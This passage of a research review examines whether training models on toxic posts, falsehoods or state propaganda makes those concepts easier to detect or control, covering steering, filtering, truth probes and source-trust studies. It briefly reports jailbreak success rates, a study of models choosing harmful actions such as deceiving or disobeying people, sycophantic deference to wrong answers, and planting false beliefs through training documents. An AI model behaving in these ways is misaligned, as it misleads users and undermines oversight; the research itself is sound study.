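Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with two common forms of post-training. The 4chan posts helped supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, only a little. After fine-tuning, ToxiGen toxicity was 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 10% model. The posts helped direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a lot. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02. The loss was nearly the same in both models.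 Under strong steering, the 10% model also resisted jailbreak attacks somewhat better: 38.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 46% for the clean model.

### Is the concept clearer, or only easier to control?

Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity has a less entangled linear representation in models trained on more toxic text. But they measured entanglement only in the toy model. In Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, and a probe can accurately detect a feature that is still badly entangled with others.

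Steering gives indirect evidence about entanglement, because steering along an entangled direction should disturb other features and raise the loss. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models but lowered ToxiGen toxicity by 33 points in the 4chan model and only 5 in the clean one, which fits a less entangled toxicity direction in the 4chan model. Strong steering raised the loss more in the 4chan model (0.61) than in the clean one (0.28), which is the opposite of what a less entangled direction should do. The same nominal strength may not push both models equally far, so these figures can't show which direction is less entangled.

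The amount of training text is another problem. Li and colleagues held the clean text constant while adding 4chan posts, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, an increase of 28%. This rules out a lack of clean text as the reason a model got worse. But no model received an equal amount of extra harmless text, so the probes may have improved simply because the 4chan model had trained for longer. The MMLU comparison did match the number of tokens, but it tests general knowledge, not the toxicity feature.

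Even a model trained on the same amount of extra C4 would not be a sufficient control, because 4chan posts differ from ordinary web pages in more than toxicity. They are short and informal, and many discuss ethnic and religious groups. ToxiGen is also about demographic groups, so the frequency explanation applies here too. A model that has seen more sentences about these groups may represent statements about them better, whether or not the sentences were abusive. A model trained on civil forum discussions of the same groups would be a more informative comparison.

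The probe comparison also covers only the models trained with 0% and 25% 4chan data, although steering worked best at 10%. If steering works because the concept is clearer, probe accuracy should also be highest near 10%. If accuracy keeps rising up to 25% while steering gets worse, something else must limit steering, or the benefit has another cause. Probing the four models in between would have shown which pattern holds.

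The p-value is also weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues don't name their test, but they compare the accuracies of the heads in two models. A standard test with so narrow an interval would give a p-value far below 0.0002, so the two figures may come from different methods. Either way, the 384 heads are not independent observations, because the heads in one model share its training text and seed, later layers build on the output of earlier ones, and all the probes used the same ToxiGen texts. If one training run happened to turn out slightly better, many heads would improve together. The independent unit is the training run, and there were only two for each mixture. More elaborate checks on the probes can't make up for having so few. The result shows that the heads of these two models differ, but it is weak evidence that a new pair of models would differ in the same way.

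Li and colleagues still have a good case that the gain in control is real. Steering acts on only 30 of the 384 heads, so the average over all heads understates what matters for it. The benefit also doesn't depend on one technique. Asking the models to avoid toxic content nearly halved the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score, from 46.08 to 24.84, but had no effect on the clean model's. DPO also benefited from the 4chan data, and neither method requires researchers to find a direction. Extra training text can't explain the whole pattern, because the number of tokens grew up to the 25% mixture but steered toxicity was lowest at 10%.

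Weak steering lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 16, well below the untreated clean model's score of about 41, so it did more than remove the toxicity that the 4chan posts had added. The crude abuse on 4chan is also quite different from ToxiGen's implicit hostility, so what the model learned seems to have carried over to another style. The 4chan posts therefore probably made toxicity easier to control in a model of this size, but it is still unknown whether they did so by giving toxicity a cleaner direction.

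### What earlier work on toxicity filters adds

The experiment extended a larger study of filtering. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. In one set of runs they used Perspective to score the documents in C4 for toxicity and removed those above a threshold. In another they used an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic statements, and separately measured how much toxic text it generated. The changes below are relative to the model trained on all of C4:

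| Documents removed | Text remaining | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The ordinary filters have the same weakness as the 4chan experiment, because stricter filtering reduces the amount of text as well as its toxicity. More text can't explain the inverse filter's benefit, because the model trained with that filter used almost 8% less text than the unfiltered one and still scored higher on all four tests of toxicity identification. It also did 1.7% better on average at question answering, while the strictest ordinary filter lowered that average by 2.7%.

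Other differences between toxic and harmless documents might explain why models trained on a larger share of toxic text identify toxicity better. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores in C4 were 2.5 times as long as average, and that toxic text tended to be of higher quality than harmless text, partly because books contain a lot of profanity and sex. An inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, may therefore also remove many short, low-quality pages. A separate filter for low-quality text, which didn't select for toxicity, improved toxicity identification by about 2%, so models can evidently get better at recognising toxicity without being deliberately trained on more of it.

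Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so they couldn't tell whether small differences, such as the inverse filter's gain on ToxiGen from 91.1 to 91.4, were due to chance. They also fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing it, so the scores measure how well a model learns to identify toxicity, not what it had already learned from pretraining. They didn't examine the models' activations, so the study supports the claim that exposure helps recognition but can't show whether a clearer feature is responsible.

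Li and colleagues probably compared models trained on a little toxic text with models trained on a lot, since even a filtered web collection will contain some insults and discussions of insults. They describe their C4 as almost free of toxicity. In the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, which had not gone through the usual filter for offensive words, 14% of the text belonged to documents that Perspective scored above 0.7 for toxicity, though Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic.

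### Text about misbehaving AI

The closest thing to a replication is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different kind of unwanted text. It tested whether stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or disobey people make a model more likely to behave that way. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary web text. Another received the same text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems chose harmful actions. A third received a similar number of documents in which AI systems chose well, and a fourth received web text with most discussion of AI removed.

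The test described situations such as designing a successor model and offered one acceptable and one harmful action. Before post-training, the models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Training text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text plus documents about harmful AI | 51% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

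After all four models went through the same post-training, the model that had seen extra documents about harmful AI made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. The 4chan experiment found the same reversal, but this model was several times larger and had only 1% more text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the explanation might also be the same, namely that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target.

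The parallel is encouraging but far from conclusive. Tice and colleagues didn't measure an internal feature, and their error bars cover variations of the prompt, not repeated training runs. The invented documents also explained why an AI system had rejected the alternative action, so a model could learn more from them than from raw 4chan posts. The increase in harmful choices seen before post-training did not appear on questions drawn from AI safety textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents. Other ways of adding text about harmful AI produced an increase in harmful choices that persisted after post-training, so the reversal does not always occur.

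Examples of good behaviour worked much better. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Good examples may help post-training more than bad ones do, even if bad ones also help.

### A case in which filtering helped

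Results from medicine suggest the opposite. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens in web text, then pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either not training them to predict those tokens or replacing the tokens with a blank marker. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but matched unfiltered models on other subjects.

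The models trained with token-level filtering of medical text generalised better from training to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered model did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a model needed detailed knowledge of a subject before it could learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford call the result surprising and contrast it with the toxicity findings of Longpre and colleagues and of Li and colleagues.

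The results may be compatible, because the tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a model has to detect that a question is medical, but it doesn't have to be able to answer it. A few unfamiliar words might be enough. Toxicity is harder to detect from subject matter, since sentences about the same group can be hostile or friendly. Propaganda is more like toxicity in this respect, because a government can write it about a harvest as easily as about a war. Even so, the medical result shows that a model's response to a kind of text is not necessarily harder to control when the model has learned little about that kind of text.

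### When the text appears

Li and colleagues varied the share of toxic text but not its timing. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) mainly varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were trained on a mixture that included modified harmful material, introduced at the beginning of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%, with only safe text before that point. To make the mixture, the researchers rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals and, in one version, inserted a special tag into harmful texts.

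Under ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe before post-training, and those that switched after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. This is consistent with the idea that removing all harmful content leaves a gap in what a model learns. But the safe-only model also missed the examples of refusals, which could also explain its poor result.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes on final-layer activations to separate safe from harmful text. The probes worked better the earlier the mixture had started, though the improvement was slight without tags and much clearer with them. Training a model to predict where tags appear directly encourages it to encode harmfulness. Raw 4chan posts contain no such labels, so the experiment is better evidence that labelled or explained exposure helps than that exposure alone does.

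Probes separated safe and harmful text best in models trained on the mixture from the beginning, but before post-training, the models that started on it later were the safest under ordinary generation. Starting early did give the best results with a special generation method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful tag. A clearer feature therefore seems to have been useful mainly when the generation method used it explicitly. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models that started earlier also saw more of the modified text in total, but argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount.

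Text used at the end of pretraining can have a disproportionate effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a version of OLMo-2-1B that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One copy received ordinary educational web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through identical supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

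After fine-tuning, the copies refused at similar rates. The researchers then applied DPO with preference data about general helpfulness, which tends to reduce refusals as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had ended pretraining on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had ended on safety text. With reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Another model, Pythia-1B, showed the same pattern under DPO.

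Two controls help to explain the result. One copy trained on essays and guidelines about how AI systems should behave. These contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, but the copy gained no consistent protection, so refusal phrases alone were evidently not enough. In the other control, Lu and colleagues gave two copies the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. If timing matters this much for toxic text too, mixing in 4chan posts evenly could produce a different result from adding them at the end.

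The protection also had drawbacks, as the copy trained on safety text refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general benchmarks. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety-trained copy kept a broader tendency to refuse, which does not mean it had a clearer concept of harm.

Lu and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between the two copies. DPO had changed the parameters of both by almost exactly the same amount, and a probe based on the direction associated with refusal did not cleanly separate them. So earlier training text can alter how a model responds to post-training without leaving a difference that this kind of probe detects. Better control is therefore weaker evidence of a clearer linear concept, including in the 4chan experiment. But the check was brief, and a more thorough search might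 find a difference elsewhere in the activations.

The effect faded as safety text became a smaller share of the training data. The advantage over web text was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens of safety text followed 49 billion other tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after four trillion. Using less safety text, with the earlier training fixed at 49 billion tokens, weakened the effect similarly, which suggests that the share of safety text matters more than the absolute amount.

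Li and colleagues worked near the small end of this range. Their best mixture contained roughly two billion tokens of 4chan posts. In a pretraining run of four trillion tokens, the same posts would make up about 0.05% of the text, and a 10% share would require 400 billion tokens of toxic posts. Larger models may need a smaller share because they have more room to represent rare features in separate directions, or because ordinary web text may already contain enough toxicity for them. An experiment with one model size can't show which of these is true. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by trial.

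## Does a model learn to tell true from false by reading falsehoods?

A false sentence can look exactly like a true one, whereas abuse usually sounds different from civil text. "The grain harvest exceeded the plan" reads the same whether or not it did, and pretraining text isn't labeled true or false. Even so, probes can separate true statements from false ones in the activations of many models, and word patterns explain little of their success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a test in which a classifier learned only from the wording of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. It scored 49% on statements about Spanish translations, no better than chance. Probes that earlier researchers had trained on activations scored 97% on the same test.

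These models therefore seem to encode truth, or at least agreement with what they have learned. One possible reason is that their training text contained falsehoods, and recognising them helped the models predict the text that followed.

### Why recognising falsehood improves prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. An article that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second. Likewise, a press release that exaggerates the wheat harvest probably exaggerates the barley harvest too.

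Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators judged whether each event mentioned was factual. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite judgement, 2.1% were false. If these had been scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have been false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This support is weaker than it appears, because annotators labelled an event false when the article presented it as not having happened. In "the minister did not resign", the resignation counts as false even though the sentence may be true. The count therefore shows that denials cluster. Errors and lies plausibly cluster too, but that remains an assumption.

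To isolate the incentive, Ravfogel and colleagues created sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a share ρ of the sequences, both attributes were correct. In the rest, the researchers drew both at random, which might give "France, Rome, Churchill, Mexican". A model that works out from "France, Rome" that the sequence is false can avoid betting on "British". When there are many possible attributes, this improves its prediction of the last token by an average of

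H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, where one bit means giving the actual token twice the probability.

If 80% of sequences are true, a model that ignores the opening pair does best by always giving the correct attribute a probability of about 80%. In a true sequence, its loss is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits higher than that of a model that correctly classifies the sequence as true or false. In a false sequence, it has only 20% left to spread over the other attributes, so its loss is log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits higher. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

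The incentive to tell true from false is greatest, at 1 bit, when half of the sequences are false. It is 0.08 bits when 1% are false and 0.14 bits when 2% are, so by this calculation, adding some falsehood to a clean corpus increases the incentive to recognise it. The incentive in real text is smaller than the formula suggests, because some sequences mix true and false claims and many predictions don't depend on whether the preceding claims were true.

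### How a model could detect a false statement

Ravfogel and colleagues found a mechanism in a transformer with a single layer whose attention always averaged over everything read so far. During training, each subject came to contribute its stored attribute, and each attribute came to subtract itself. The reverse also happened: attributes contributed the subject they belonged to, and subjects subtracted themselves. In an idealised version, the opening pair leaves this remainder in the activations:

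a × (stored attribute − attribute in the text) + b × (subject the attribute belongs to − subject in the text)

For "France, Paris", both brackets are zero. For "France, Rome", the remainder is a mixture of "Paris minus Rome" and "Italy minus France". In trained models, the terms may cancel only partly, but a wrong attribute still leaves a larger remainder than the right one.

Normalisation, a standard operation, then rescales the activations to a fixed overall size. A true pair leaves little remainder, so normalisation amplifies everything else, including the prediction for the next attribute, and the model assigns a high probability to Churchill being British. The prediction is less certain after a false pair because the remainder takes up much of the fixed size.

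Normalisation also produces the linear feature. Before normalisation, no weighted sum can separate true sequences from false ones, because different errors leave remainders in different directions. After it, any component that all the sequences share, such as the one that marks a token's position, is larger in the true sequences than in the false ones, and a probe can detect this difference.

A model can only make this comparison after it has stored the correct fact. When the researchers trained all parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true, it memorised nearly all the facts within 1,000 batches. At that stage it also confidently predicted the correct attribute in false sequences, where that prediction was wrong. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, and the model became less confident in false sequences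 at about the same time.

In the simplified model with fixed attention, true and false sequences became separable even when all the training sequences were true. As a by-product of learning the facts, the model learned to subtract an attribute from its stored copy, which also distinguished false sequences it had never seen. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained the attention as well, still on true sequences only, the separation did not emerge. The opening pair did not help predict the last token, so the model learned to attend only to the current subject and lost the information it needed for the comparison.

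False text therefore matters in this experiment because it gives the model a training incentive to keep distinguishing true statements from false ones. The separation still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false, though it took longer. An ordinary filtered web corpus almost certainly contains a larger share of falsehoods, which weakens the case for adding more. But this result may not carry over to web text, because the toy model saw each fact thousands of times and its false statements always came in pairs.

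### Truth in models trained on real language

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of English sentences about real facts, in which both sentences were true or both were false. They trained ordinary small transformers on one type of fact at a time, such as where people work. The models again memorised first and separated true from false later. Because each model learned only one type of fact, the experiment can't show whether the feature would carry over to other types.

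In Llama 3 8B, they tested sentences about which languages people speak. Putting two false sentences before the test sentence instead of two true ones made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable, as the hypothesis predicts. Steering the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones generally made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The feature therefore influences what the model writes, as well as being readable.

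They also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its pretraining. Each test text consisted of four factual statements. They measured how often the model completed the last one correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the statements before it were true:

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
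| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two abilities mostly grew together, without the clear gap between phases seen in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The same incentive might still operate through a different mechanism, but nobody varied the amount of false text in Pythia's training, so the results can't show that falsehoods caused the feature.

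Large models may also represent truth along more than one direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites work in which probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes of early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and a more general truth direction becomes dominant by the middle layers.

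Another limitation is that the true attribute in the toy model is just the one that appears most often with a subject. If most of the training text gave Rome as the capital of France, the same mechanism would flag Paris as false.

### Falsehoods that follow a rule

Random errors don't represent propaganda well, because propaganda repeats the same falsehoods, such as an inflated harvest figure printed month after month. Suppose that false sequences always gave France the capital Rome and Churchill the nationality Mexican. Identifying which kind of sequence it was reading would still reduce the model's loss by H₂(ρ) bits, because it could then predict the last token with certainty instead of dividing its probability between two versions. Consistent falsehoods therefore give a model as much reason as random errors do to distinguish the two kinds of sequence. But nothing except frequency would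 indicate which version was true, and the model could memorise the false one just as easily.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether small models prefer correct or incorrect solutions to mathematical problems after training on both. Each training corpus contained 5,000 problems, and each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

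Researchers usually measure such a preference by checking how often a model gives the correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference when there are many possible wrong answers. Imagine a model that gives the correct answer 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong ones. It wins every comparison by 50% to 5%, although it considers an error just as likely as a correct answer. Krestnikov instead adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

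share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + ΣP(wrong)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many wrong answers there are. The results differ greatly from the pairwise scores:

| Model size (parameters) | Pairwise score, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
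| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

On this measure, only the largest model favored correct answers over random errors. It scored 9 points above the neutral value, compared with 37 points on the pairwise score. Small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training, which lowers the correct answer's share, so their low shares don't mean that they favored errors. On a related corpus with no false answers, the correct answer's share was 99.7% in the largest model and 64.1% in the smallest.

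When the false answers followed one consistent rule, no model preferred the correct answer more often than the false one. The models preferred the correct answer on slightly less than 50% of problems because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. When both answers were the same length, the largest model preferred the correct one on 49.3% of problems.

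These measurements led Krestnikov to withdraw three claims from an earlier version of the work. The main one was that models filter out a false system more strongly the longer its description is. This had seemed to be supported by a rise in the pairwise score from 47% to 79% when a corpus used two false rules instead of one. But the share stayed at 48%, and the score rose only because the same probability was divided between two wrong answers. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that correct answers do worse than chance against a consistent false rule and that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors.

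One separate experiment doesn't fit the pattern. In it, a single rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a derivation and left the other steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% in the largest model and above 50% at every other size. A falsehood can therefore follow one consistent rule and still be at a disadvantage, though Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this result.

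Whether a model can predict the errors seems to matter more than how complicated they are. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov compared random errors with errors whose size depended on the last digit of a number in the problem. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with predictable ones. But even with predictable errors, the model gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer determined by the digit. The lower share might therefore mean only that the model was less sure of its arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems.

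The influence of consistent errors depended strongly on their frequency. When they outnumbered correct answers by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20, in 90%. The pairwise score is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Random errors had much less influence. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct answer's share in the 86-million-parameter model was 36.1%, well above the 20% expected from frequencies alone. A ministry that always gives the same false figure may therefore need only a modest majority to prevail, much smaller than the one needed by officials who contradict each other.

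Krestnikov found some evidence that this carries over to ordinary prose. One corpus paired Wikipedia paragraphs with copies in which he consistently replaced names, for example writing "Japan" for every "France". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. These experiments measure which answer a model favours, not what its activations encode, so a model that favours neither might still have a clear internal feature for which version a text follows.

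### Truthful and untruthful sources

A source that is wrong about one subject may well be wrong about others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models group sources into "personas". Encyclopaedias and careful newspapers share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and conspiracy sites share other features. A model that infers the persona behind a text can predict whether the text's other claims will be true, even on an unfamiliar subject.

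To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave the model Alpaca questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. A probe could predict to some extent whether an answer would be true from the model's activations as it read the question, before it began to answer. The probe's score peaked at about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall. In a second test, fine-tuning the model on true answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary question-and-answer collections produced no improvement.

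The model could hardly have learned the answers on one subject from facts about another, so it must have learned something more general. That may have been a concept of truth, or just a tendency to answer "no", since many of the questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

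Joshi and colleagues also created artificial sources that wrote equations with invented operators. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator might truly mean addition, giving 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, but a source that wrongly used it for subtraction would give 1. In one version of the experiment, some sources were almost always right and others almost always wrong. In the other, every source was right about some operators and wrong about others.

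A further test added a source that had been right about three operators and had the model predict its answers for a fourth. When the training data included consistently truthful sources, the model predicted correct answers. Without them, it predicted wrong answers, because the most similar source in training had been wrong about that operator. Mixing true and false text was therefore not enough without sources that tended to be right about different things.

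Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever kind of source the model was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. If so, a model can learn a ministry's version of events without losing the accurate one.

However, Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. The model therefore learned to recognise a group of sources that agree with one another, rather than one that describes the world correctly. Newspapers that all print the same ministry's releases would also form such a group. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments show that models can also separate true from false without cues from style or source, so the persona account may explain only part of this ability.

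In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested how stable such abilities are. They gave saved versions of the OLMo 3 models prompts containing correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims. They then asked about common misconceptions and about claims that sound wrong but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to recognise truth should do well on these, unlike one that had learned only what sounds true. The models switched repeatedly between the two patterns during pretraining.

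Personas were similarly unstable. After two trillion tokens of training, the 32-billion-parameter model could reliably name a historical figure from about 100 biographical details. But in one case, its accuracy on questions that required connecting that identity to other facts swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next, while its scores on common benchmarks stayed steady. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent training text may determine which prevails. A researcher who compares only one saved version of each model could therefore mistake a temporary swing for an effect of the training data.

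### Learning which sources to rely on

A model that recognises an unreliable source might also learn less from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model on statements such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag representing the source. The training data also included questions and answers about each alias. When the statement carried one tag, the answers always fitted the person named, so "xyz" was a queen, but when it carried another tag, they never did.

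In the next stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers to confirm or contradict them. When later asked about these aliases, the model relied more on statements with the reliable tag, so it had learned from the earlier facts to learn more from statements with that tag. The difference was small but held over 20 runs with different seeds.

When the tags matched the accuracy of the statements only 95% of the time, a tag could outweigh other evidence in the training text. The model absorbed false statements from the mostly reliable source more than true statements from the mostly unreliable one, even though questions and answers in that text contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones.

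The model does not seem to have stored which tag introduced each alias, since a probe could not identify the tag while the model answered a question about that alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the difference arose during training instead. In their explanation, after the first stage, training on a statement with the reliable tag changed the model's parameters in ways that also changed its answers to related questions.

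It is uncertain how much of this happens in real pretraining. The effect weakened as batches got larger, but the model also learned everything else less well. On one type of question, statements with a new tag influenced the model more than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a related test with more natural text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented biographies that contradicted each other. For example, a newspaper article and a novel might give different birthplaces for the same person. The model favoured the newspaper's version over the novel's in 64% of comparisons. It also favoured newspapers over social media (61%) and correct spelling over poor spelling (60%). In a related family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

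To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper. For some people, they added neutral biographies, most of which agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then favoured those newspapers even when it learned about other people, who had no neutral biographies. When the neutral biographies agreed equally with both groups, it had no preference. Adding supporting texts also removed the model's existing preference for newspaper style over novels, and reversed it when nine texts supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's.

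In these experiments, the model treats a source as reliable when it agrees with most of the other text. Agreement is usually a sensible guide, but if a government controls most newspapers, an accurate independent newspaper could look unreliable. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial biographies and did not test the explanation in pretraining. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) offers some evidence that ordinary training produces comparable preferences. It reports that models trained on images and text learned estimates of the credibility of eight news outlets, and that these estimates correlate with a media-monitoring website's ratings.

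Telling true from false is a different ability from using information in a prompt about how reliable a source is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a source's answer more often when the prompt describes the source as more accurate. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), raising the source's stated accuracy from 20% to 90% increased the rate at which Gemma adopted a wrong answer from 1.3% to 58.6%, but hardly changed the rate for GPT-5.4. The two models tested in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shifted towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt described the predictor as never right.

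Recognising a falsehood also doesn't stop a model from absorbing it in training. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models could easily identify documents with disclaimers as false when asked, but training on those documents still changed what the models treated as true. The disclaimers weakened this effect only for the most implausible claims.

### When a false claim stands out

A model can learn something about truth from a ministry's inflated harvest figure if it has other accounts to compare the figure with. Suppose the training text also includes import records, farmers' letters and a foreign newspaper's estimates, all of which point to a poor harvest. The ministry's figure conflicts with what the model has stored from those sources. Detecting the conflict helps the model predict the ministry's other figures, which are probably inflated too. If the ministry is the only source on the subject,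 the model has no conflict to detect, so it stores the ministry's figure as fact, and an honest report that appears later looks wrong.

The number of different stories matters too. Officials who first deny the shortage, then blame saboteurs and then blame the weather produce something closer to random errors, which gives the accurate account an advantage. When forty newspapers print one agreed figure, their reports are closer to Krestnikov's consistent rule. They also resemble the majority that made a source look reliable in the biography experiments, even though all forty reports come from one office.

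Mostly accurate propaganda should be especially hard to detect. A state news agency may report football results, appointments and road closures correctly every day. These reports agree with other text and make the agency look reliable, which could help its occasional false claims spread, as the mostly reliable tag did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work. The agency's false claims also don't cluster, so finding one does little to help predict the next.

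The independent accounts may therefore contribute as much to a clearer feature of truth as the falsehoods do. Even a very good truth feature would miss some propaganda. If a release gives the correct figure for wheat but leaves out the failed potato crop, comparing its claims with stored facts will reveal no conflict.

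## What has training on state propaganda been shown to do?

The main evidence on actual propaganda, rather than stand-ins such as toxic posts and invented falsehoods, comes from Waight and colleagues, whose article in *Nature* combines six studies. They looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in training data, trained a model on it, and searched for its effects in commercial chatbots. Their results strongly support the conclusion that such text changes how models describe governments. They did not test whether it also helps a model recognise propaganda.

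### How much state media reaches training data

Waight and colleagues compared two collections of state-coordinated media with the roughly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages. The first collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers counted a CulturaX document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article.

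About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is around 41 times the number of Chinese Wikipedia documents in CulturaX. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword, and was close to the average for football and the weather. Most matches shared only some passages with a state article, often because a web page combined several items. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of this text.

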